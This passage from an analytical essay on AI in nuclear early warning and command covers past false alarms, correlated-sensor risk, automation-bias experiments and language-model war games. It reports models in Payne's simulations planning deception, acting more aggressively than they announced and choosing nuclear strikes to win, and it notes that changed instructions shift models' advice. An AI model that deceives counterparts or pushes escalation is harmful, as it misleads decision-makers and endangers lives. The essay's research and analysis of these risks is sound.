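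Software that checks for faulty equipment might have helped, since it should detect contradictory numbers. But Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, asks in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) what would have happened if an AI system had generated an assessment for the screen in place of the random numbers. A model that turned the same bad data into a plausible assessment and sent it to every command post would have removed two of the officers' three reasons for doubt.

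On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service that year falsely reported five American missile launches. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies the probable cause as sunlight on high clouds above an American missile base in Montana. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's view, and the system mistook the glare for missile exhaust. The officer in command, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* recounts that he also distrusted the new satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. His reputation as the man who saved the world is probably exaggerated, because the Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing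 an attack, and officers above him would also have had to believe the warning.

Of the four alarms, a modern model would have had the best chance of preventing this one, because Russia has since built up a large record of such natural effects, which it lacked in 1983. Petrov relied instead on a belief about how wars begin, which a model could not learn from infrared images. His belief could have been wrong, since an attacker might open with a few missiles aimed at command posts. The Soviet Union then apparently solved the problem with a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle.

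A count of the more serious American alerts gives a rough idea of how much AI could do. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater list the causes:

- A radar mistook a falling rocket body for a missile.
- The Soviet Union launched four missiles for training, and one produced an unusual forecast of where it might land.
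- Test software reached NORAD's live display.
- The faulty chip put false numbers into NORAD's messages.

Better classification of sensor data might have made the first two conferences unnecessary. It would not have helped with the other two, because the sensors were working properly and the errors arose in the computers behind them.

Officials disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the June 1980 alarms had in no way brought the United States close to starting a nuclear war. GAO, Congress's auditor, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since starting a bomber's engines is a premature reaction but a long way from a launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the same errors could have had worse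 results during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

### What an alarm is worth

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers had a second source of information that showed no attack. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, explains why a second source is so valuable and how AI could make it less so. The rule gives the probability of an attack once an alarm has sounded:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

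The last term, P(alarm), includes both true and false alarms. Suppose an attack is under way during 1 in 100,000 sensor checks. The sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 checks made when there is no attack. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Over 10 million occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms would be real, so there would be a 9% chance that any given alarm signalled an attack. False alarms would outnumber real ones by ten to one because attacks are so rare, even though the sensor is very accurate. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

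| What officers see | True alarms | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The same, with a tenth as many false alarms | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Alarms from two sensors that share a model | 98 | 500 | 16% |
| An alarm from one sensor in a crisis, when 1 occasion in 1,000 is an attack | 9,900 | 1,000 | 91% |

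The second row shows what good AI might achieve. Cutting false alarms to a tenth would be a great improvement, but an alarm would still be as likely to be false as real. Adding a second independent sensor with the same error rates would help far more. Both sensors would raise a false alarm together only once in 100 million occasions without an attack, so two alarms would leave almost no doubt that an attack was under way.

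The fourth row assumes that both feeds pass through the same model, so that when one gives a false alarm, there is a 50% chance that the other will too. The second alarm then raises the probability of an attack only from 9% to 16%. Officers who wrongly believed the sensors were independent would think an attack almost certain when it was unlikely. In 1979, people in several headquarters saw the same apparent attack on their screens, but all the screens showed data from one computer.

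Sensors could come to share a model if a government bought the software for its satellites and radars from the same company, trained two programs on the same simulated attacks, or used one program to merge all the data before an officer saw any of it. Shanahan warns that an error in one model could spread through connected systems and have much larger effects further up. The American requirement for sensors that work on different physical principles does not prevent this, because a satellite and a radar can be physically independent while the software that interprets their data is not. The separation therefore has to extend to the code, the training data and preferably the people who wrote them. NORAD set a precedent in June 1980 when it switched to a backup computer. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown assured Carter that the backup's hardware and software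 were completely different from those that had failed.

If one sensor raises the alarm but a second, independent sensor detects nothing, the chance of attack in this example falls from 9% to about 0.1%. Merging the two feeds into a single threat score could hide that disagreement, so officers need to see each sensor's data separately, even if the merged picture is good.

The same alarm from the same sensor is much more convincing in a crisis, because an attack is already more likely. That is reasonable if the crisis has made an attack a hundred times more likely. But a government can also become more afraid than the danger warrants, and its rival's precautions may add to the fear. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and react, and a US defence official could not promise that they would not.

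The risk of a mistaken launch can rise even when false alarms fall, because it depends on both how many false alarms reach a leader and how often the leader acts on one. Suppose a leader would launch on 1 in 1,000 alarms from the original sensor but on 1 in 50 from the improved one, because its alarms are right half the time. A thousand false alarms from the original sensor would then lead to one mistaken launch on average, and a hundred from the improved one would lead to two. Nobody knows how real leaders would behave, but better software could increase the danger if trust in it grew faster than its accuracy.

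### Learning from attacks that have never happened

A government could limit that trust to what the software's error rate justified, if it could measure that rate. Every day without an attack adds recordings of sunlight, weather, satellites and debris, which engineers can use to train a model and test how often it raises false alarms. To be 95% confident that false alarms occur on fewer than 1 in 10,000 occasions, testers would need to see none in about 30,000 independent occasions.

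This is harder than it sounds because the readings must be independent. Thirty thousand readings from the same clear night are hardly better than one, and they don't show what happens at the equinox. The alarms at Thule and in 1983 each depended on an arrangement of sun, moon and sensor that the designers had not foreseen. A model can pass a very long test that omits the one condition that would cause it to make an error.

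There is almost no data for testing whether a system would detect a real attack. By the same statistical reasoning, showing that it detects at least 99% of attacks would take about 300 attacks without a miss, and no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack. Missile tests and space launches supply real data on rocket exhaust and flight paths, but they usually involve only one or a few rockets. An all-out attack might involve hundreds, with decoys and jamming, while some of the sensors were being destroyed.

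Engineers therefore have to simulate attacks, and a simulation contains its designers' assumptions about what an attack would look like. If engineers use the same simulation to train and test a model, the model can score almost perfectly by learning those assumptions. They can reduce the problem by having a separate team build the test attacks, but both teams will still be guessing how an enemy would attack. Shanahan doubts that any current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and war games essential but insufficient.

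An enemy's weapons and tactics also change. Using old examples to identify new threats predates AI. In 1980, American satellites recognised missiles by comparing their heat with that of Soviet missiles they had observed before. But a learned model is harder to inspect than a written rule, so engineers may not know how it will respond to an unfamiliar engine or a weapon that manoeuvres in flight. An opponent who knew about the model could also try to deceive it or its sensors, so it might fail against an enemy even if it had handled natural phenomena well.

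Each change to the software raises the same questions. After the alarm of 3 June 1980, NORAD installed a program to stop the false data, but the program failed to stop it three days later. The fault involved a string of zeros and 2s, which is far simpler than anything a neural network does. In 1981, GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to NORAD's mission. A government that puts a general-purpose model into early warning could repeat the mistake of adapting an unsuitable system.

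The lack of data on real attacks does not rule out machine learning in early warning. Older software has never been tested against a real attack either, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false warnings of a missile attack. The lack of data matters most when officials want to use a model's confidence in place of another sensor, because nobody can check whether the model is right 99% of the time when it reports 99% certainty.

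### Would officers catch the mistake?

If engineers can't rule out errors, safety depends on people noticing them. Brown told Carter in 1980 that human safeguards had worked well. Podvig's reconstruction of 3 June is less reassuring. It also casts doubt on the claim that faster software would give leaders more time. The first false missiles appeared on SAC's screens at 2.25 a.m. By 2.28, NORAD had reported that no sensor had detected anything, but SAC did not end its alert until 2.58.

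Officers had the right answer after three minutes but took another thirty to act on it fully. Their checklists were written on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any moment, and did not allow them simply to declare that they distrusted the display. On 6 June, SAC sent its crews back to their aircraft even though officers already knew that the equipment was producing false data. AI could save time where people are still searching for the answer, as they were at Thule, but it could not have saved most of those thirty minutes unless SAC had also changed its procedures. SAC did change them afterwards, telling its duty officer that, under most conditions, he should compare NORAD's warnings with data straight from the sensors before alerting the crews.

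Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The opposite error, rejecting a machine that is right, is called algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths in air defence, where crews also have only minutes to decide. In 2003, automated identification errors by American Patriot missile batteries, whose crews routinely relied on the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

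*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. The 9,000 participants, 1,000 adults from each of nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

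Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who got every practice round wrong followed the AI over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores.

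These results show how much people rely on AI, but less clearly whether they rely on it too much, because participants who took good advice are counted the same as those who took bad advice. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, while a warning officer has more training and a much stronger reason to be careful.

In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the civilians in 9.0%. About half of the advice was right, so the rates were roughly twice as high when the AI was wrong, at about 8%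 for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age, skill and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. A sensible officer should likewise rely more on a new system once it has been well tested, and this result is the best evidence so far that military training might protect against automation bias.

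This evidence is limited. The cadets were volunteers and made only 20 errors of this kind between them. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, so the date may explain some of the difference. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that the cadets' training had not reduced algorithm aversion. But the totals suggest that this figure includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it, so it is a poor measure of distrust.

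The experiment also left out the mistakes that would matter most in early warning. Participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the researchers could not measure how often people miss something because the machine does not flag it. An officer could miss a real missile this way if his software had discarded its track. He also would not usually have a clear picture to check the advice against. He would see a processed assessment of events thousands of kilometres away, so his task would be closer to the harder rounds, which the researchers excluded because nobody could verify the answer.

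There is little other research on whether officers or analysts over-trust AI advice. Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to test automation bias directly in a military population. They cite surveys by Paul Lushenko, some with Robert Sparrow, in which some American military respondents trusted AI in principle but were cautious about how the armed forces should use and supervise it. These attitudes are encouraging, but they do not show what the same people would do during an alarm.

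An older finding is more worrying for early warning. In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues quote, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If a model prevented nearly all false alarms for ten years, officers would have good reason to trust it and would rarely need to question it. They would then be less prepared to question a false alarm that got through than the officers of 1980, who dealt with doubtful signals every day.

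### Using AI to question an alarm

A government could keep much of the benefit by using AI only to cast doubt on an alarm, never to confirm one. If the model recognised sunlit clouds, a falling rocket body or a broken sensor, officers would have a reason to wait. If it found no such explanation, they would still need confirmation from a second, independent sensor before telling the president that an attack was under way. Officers would then not mistake an error shared between models for confirmation. Engineers could also test the model on recorded false alarms, which are much more plentiful than attacks.

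The drawback of this arrangement is that it could hinder the response to a real attack. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms would lead officers to ignore a true one, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have coped with an attack that began with stray data in the system. An enemy who could make the model dismiss a real launch might delay retaliation by several minutes. A country with secure submarines can accept that delay, but a country that relies on vulnerable missiles would find it much harder. Its leaders would also be under the most pressure to let the model confirm attacks as well as dismiss them.

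## Do AI advisers push a crisis towards nuclear use?

Officers who have confirmed an attack, or who fear that one is coming, still have to advise their president on what to do. Language models could help with that advice, and researchers have tested what they might recommend. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and in 20 of its 21 war games at least one side reached the level Payne classed as nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for recommendations instead, and fewer than 2% of the answers about escalation favoured using nuclear weapons. Neither test included a person taking the advice, and the differences in their design probably explain much of the gap between their results.

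### How a language-model war game works

Researchers write a scenario that describes the countries, their forces and their quarrel, and tell the model which country it leads. On each turn, the model receives an account of events so far and picks from a list of permitted actions. A program works out the consequences and starts the next turn. The researchers rate each action's severity numerically, from peace talks up to nuclear attack, and combine the ratings into an escalation score. A language model's output is partly random, so the same opening can end in peace in one run and war in the next, and researchers have to repeat each game many times and compare the results.

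Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models by having them lead invented nations for 14 simulated days, with 27 actions to choose from. The models tended to start arms races, escalated suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, a member of the team, later said that "the AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", an American Cold War general known for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons. According to The Decoder, she added that the models seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation, and that her team did not really know why.

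Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national-security experts in a two-move crisis between the United States and China. The experts played teams of officials advising the president, and their tasks included setting rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. Models simulated the same teams. People and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the rest, and the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion or just list actions. Giving the simulated players different backgrounds did not reproduce the differences among real experts. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether models are more likely than people to use nuclear weapons.

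### Payne's simulated crises

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played once against itself. The models played the leaders of two countries that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army and a leader who took risks. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the country that held more territory at that point won.

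On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, then announced an intended action and chose a real one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, with a single tactical nuclear strike on a military target at 450. The side that chose the higher-scoring action gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

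| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it threatened the enemy's cities or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Announced action matched the real one | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

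The wins exclude games in which a model played against itself. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. After an action at any nuclear level, including signalling, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time. For actions scored at 450 or more, Payne gives the figure as 18% in one place and 14% in another.

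Payne told Axios he was surprised by how readily the models grasped the uses of deception. In its private reasoning, Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait". Claude's announcements matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels, but when it chose actions scored between 200 and 500, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

The models planned to mislead, but the game made it hard to tell how well they could. According to Payne's description, a model saw its rival's announcement only after both had moved, along with the rival's real action. An announcement could therefore shape expectations about later turns but not disguise the current move. Payne's most dramatic example is also weaker evidence of deception than it looks. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign, but the action it announced on that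 last turn was the one it chose.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour far more than the other models'. In a typical game without a deadline, its highest action was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175). In games with a deadline, its median highest action was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It reached 450 or more in all eight games with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. In one game, the side with more territory on turn 15 would win the rights to a mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn, and wrote in its reasoning that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

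This is the most important result for nuclear command, where a president may have only minutes to decide. A government that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Claude made this mistake during the games when it treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weak resolve, shortly before losing to GPT-5.2.

But the deadline may not have been the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, the prompt said that an enemy nuclear attack was imminent and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, it said that losing would mean the destruction of the regime and that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline could separate them.

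### What the rules rewarded

A model that made a concession in Payne's game risked losing territory, and territory decided the winner. Avoiding war and limiting deaths did not count towards winning. A model could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack unless its opponent did the same on the same turn. A real leader who did this would expect retaliation from surviving submarines. The absence of concessions is therefore less puzzling than Payne suggests, although a model whose choices depended on more than the score might still have made one.

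Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5–15% chance of turning into one that was one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew that it was unintended. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only make actions more severe, and that there were 46 of them in 21 games. They caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In one, GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning and the game replaced it with an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, in the scenario that told players to strike first.

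Some press reports made the results sound worse. In 86% of games, the software substituted a more severe action at random, but Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* reported this as the share of games in which the models chose actions that exceeded their own reasoning. Payne's category of "tactical use" is also too broad, because it covers everything scored at 450 or more, including threats against cities (850) and final warnings (950), which involve no explosion. A nuclear weapon may therefore have gone off in somewhat fewer than 95% of games.

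League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, expected to see the same escalation but at first did not. In the first version of the game in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again in the second version, where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, that side was ordered to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. League and Dawson suspect that the escalation comes from the goals of the game, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot prove it.

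Another explanation is the models' training text. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts secret. A model trained on the public record would therefore learn the threats but not the doubts.

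Both explanations are probably partly right. The rules alone can't explain why different models behaved so differently under the same rules. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, it was using nuclear weapons by turn 4. These two games had different scenarios, but the models also behaved differently across the whole tournament. The training text alone can't explain League and Dawson's results, since changing one side's instructions was enough to turn a peaceful game into a nuclear war.

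### Asking for a recommendation

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by specialists. About half concerned a crisis or war in which a nuclear-armed state had to decide how far to escalate. Each model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country was making the decision, added sentences that raised the pressure, shuffled the options and asked each question five times. This produced about 380,000 answers across all subjects tested.

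Each of the eight models recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. The eight included GPT-5.2, which reached 450 or more in every one of Payne's games with a deadline.

The two results are closer than they look, because one is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices in each. If every choice had an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include it at least once. At 2%, the share would still be 47%. The LessWrong post estimates that even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level at most 11% of the time. Choices in a real crisis are not independent, but if a government consulted a model dozens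 of times, the chance that it recommended nuclear use at least once could be high even with a low rate per answer.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. This share ranged from 13% for Gemini to 42% for DeepSeek. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Asking many times would reveal the inconsistency, but not a bias that affects every answer.

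Small changes to the question could also change the recommendations. Across all models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of recommendations when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this gap may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

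The language of the prompt can have a similar effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made a model the strategic adviser to a country with nuclear weapons whose rival had none. After nine rounds of scripted escalation, the model chose one final action. Some models recommended a nuclear strike much less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A strike won the game and the rival could not retaliate, so the study tested whether a model would hold back when nothing deterred it from striking. It provides little evidence about how a model would advise a president whose own cities were at risk.

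Many war games use invented countries, partly to keep models from relying on what they have learned about real ones. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test from November, asked models whether to destroy an enemy missile battery if doing so would save 1,000 civilians and kill 1,000 on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in none of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were American, 21 when they came from a fictional country and 27 when they were Chinese. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern. The samples are small and come from a personal blog, and the strike was not nuclear. But if the pattern holds, tests with fictional countries could misrepresent how a model would advise in a real crisis, and results for one model may not apply even to a similar model from the same company.

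### Playing a leader and advising one

| Study | Model's role | Nuclear options | Human players for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | National leader | Yes | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Team advising a president | No | 107 experts |
| Payne | National leader | Yes | None |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser | Yes | None |
| Touchent | Adviser | Yes, for one side | None |

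None of these studies compared models with people on the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is hard to say whether 2% is a low or high rate. Records of real crises can supply part of the missing baseline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about sovereignty over Greenland, compares the behaviour of eight models with that of governments in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. None of those disputes led to the use of nuclear weapons, so the record can show whether models threaten or give way too often, but not how people would behave when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

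The models had nothing real to lose, and Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher whom Jacobs quotes, suggests that they may not understand stakes as people do. Human players have nothing real to lose either, and League and Dawson note that games encourage them to act more than they would in life. A fair comparison would put models and people in the same artificial situation. Panda and Reddie warn that games between models show how models behave, not how a nuclear war between human governments would go. This is a good reason not to treat Payne's results as a forecast of war, but a government considering buying an AI adviser needs to know how models behave.

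An adviser's influence also depends on the person who receives the advice. A president can ignore a reckless suggestion, or follow it because it came from a machine. Critics of AI in early warning worry about the second response, known as automation bias. What the person already wants can also change the advice. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) tested a model that advised a vice-president on whether to put more money into an earlier investment. When the investment had done well and the vice-president wanted to add money, the model agreed in 28 of 500 cases. When the vice-president wanted to move the money elsewhere, it recommended adding to the old investment in 429. A model that opposes what its user wants might restrain an aggressive president, but it might also push a cautious one towards escalation. The five studies in the table did not vary what the leader already wanted to do.

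### Evidence that AI advice could help

Supporters of AI advice expect it to give leaders more time and more choices. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy on President Biden's National Security Council, suggested that AI could combine intelligence faster and leave the president more time to decide. He said it could also identify targets that had already been destroyed or did not matter to the president's aims, so that the president could use fewer weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that AI could help leaders explore where escalation tends to run out of control and where they could contain it. These uses are plausible, but neither source reports a test of them.

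The war games provide the best evidence that models can offer ways out of a crisis. In League and Dawson's first two versions, the models found their own ways to avoid war. In Jensen's test, Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, though it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use. In one game of Payne's scenario about an imminent attack, Claude began by returning to its pre-crisis positions. With caution similar to Stanislav Petrov's in 1983, it explained that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could itself cause a war.

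Users may be able to encourage this caution. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated a version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with two simple changes that an ordinary user could make, and escalation fell substantially. This weakens the claim that the models are bound to escalate, but it also means an official who wanted aggressive advice could probably get it by changing the instructions.

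Planning is a safer use, because people have time to check the results. Panda and Reddie recommend using models to write scenarios, suggest how an enemy might respond and analyse notes from games between people. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, an institute at George Mason University, fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers played against a Russian side run by ChatGPT. The organisers prompted the model to weigh the risk of escalation before each move. Such a game can give officers practice against an unfamiliar opponent, but how aggressively the Russian side plays depends partly on what the organisers tell the model to consider.

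An experiment with human players found no sign that a rival's AI makes people more aggressive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the 2023 experiment, in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security managed a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. Some knew how much AI the rival was using, and others did not. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and both looked for ways to slow the crisis down through diplomacy. With so few players, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also did not test how people respond to advice from their own AI, only how they react to an opponent's.

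### An experiment that would settle it

League and Dawson propose a test of whether escalation comes from the models or from the games. Researchers would keep the scenario and model version fixed while varying whether the model chooses from a menu or writes its own moves, and whether it sets its own goals or receives them. This would take only a few hundred runs. Adding a deadline to half of them would also show whether GPT-5.2's behaviour changed because of time pressure or because the scenarios were more alarming. If the model escalated only when given the goal of winning, the main remedy would be to control its instructions, but if it escalated in every variant of the test, the problem would lie in the model.

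To find out whether AI advisers push people towards nuclear use, researchers would need to put teams of officials or officers in the same simulated crisis, though this would still leave out the president. They would assign the teams at random to have no extra adviser, a human adviser or an AI adviser, and give half of each group a short deadline. They would record how far each team escalated, how long it took to decide, and whether it considered a way out that it would otherwise have missed. Critics of AI advisers would be right if the teams with AI escalated further than both other groups, especially under the deadline. Supporters would be right if those teams took more time, found more alternatives and used nuclear weapons less often.

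Such a trial would be expensive. If 20% of teams without AI used nuclear weapons, researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 10% among teams with AI. Lamparth and colleagues recruited 107 people. Researchers could use fewer teams if they measured escalation on a scale instead of counting only nuclear use. They would also have to test the system that officials would use, with its instructions and documents, and repeat at least part of the trial whenever the supplier replaced the model.

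## Would a state that held back be left exposed?

A government that saw little use in AI advisers might still want AI in its nuclear command system (NC3) because it feared how a rival would use the technology. If a rival could use AI to find the government's submarines, block its launch orders or shoot down its missiles, the government might lose the ability to retaliate. The claim that AI in nuclear forces is a military necessity rests on this fear, and it holds only if a rival's AI can endanger a country's deterrent and AI in that country's own NC3 would reduce the danger.

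### What a disarming strike requires

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about this danger in *Foreign Affairs* and explained their argument in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They examine mutual assured destruction, in which each side can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike. AI could help an attacker escape retaliation by destroying the whole enemy arsenal at once (a "splendid first strike"), disabling the enemy's NC3, or intercepting the missiles that survive. But they expect deterrence to last, because an attacker has to find every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at the same moment and can't rehearse the attack.

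The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are less confident that arsenals will survive. Their 2017 paper, *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was undermining states' ability to hide and protect their weapons. Their strongest evidence concerns silos. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Most of the increase came from better navigation and guidance, so silos became vulnerable without modern AI.

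If an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, and each warhead had a 90% chance of destroying its target, an average of 20 silos would survive. With two warheads for each silo, an average of two would survive, and the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13%. These figures assume that each warhead succeeds or fails independently and that the defender doesn't fire first.

Specialists disagree about whether two surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says most academics think they would, since even a few warheads could devastate the attacker's cities. But American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, a rival's AI could weaken a state's deterrent well before it made a perfect first strike possible, because a rival that expected less damage might take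 greater risks in a crisis.

### Searching for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar used to search for surface wakes. It could also help underwater drones patrol for longer.

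*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) calculates how long a search for missile submarines might take. In its example, ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines that patrol an area of 3 million square kilometres. The example favours the hunters by assuming that they know which part of the area each target is in, always detect a target within 10 kilometres, never have a false alarm and meet no resistance.

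If the targets stayed still, the hunters could sweep the whole area in 63 days and find all five. Moving targets can slip into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of finding a given submarine after t days is then roughly:

P = 1 − e^(−t/60)

The chance of finding all five is P to the fifth power. The last two rows of the table match Stefanick's results, and the first two apply the same formula to a shorter search.

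| Length of search | Chance of finding one given submarine | Chance of finding all five |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 11% | Under 0.01% |
| 7 days, searching ten times as fast | 69% | 15% |
| 60 days | 63% | 10% |
| 180 days | 95% | 77% |

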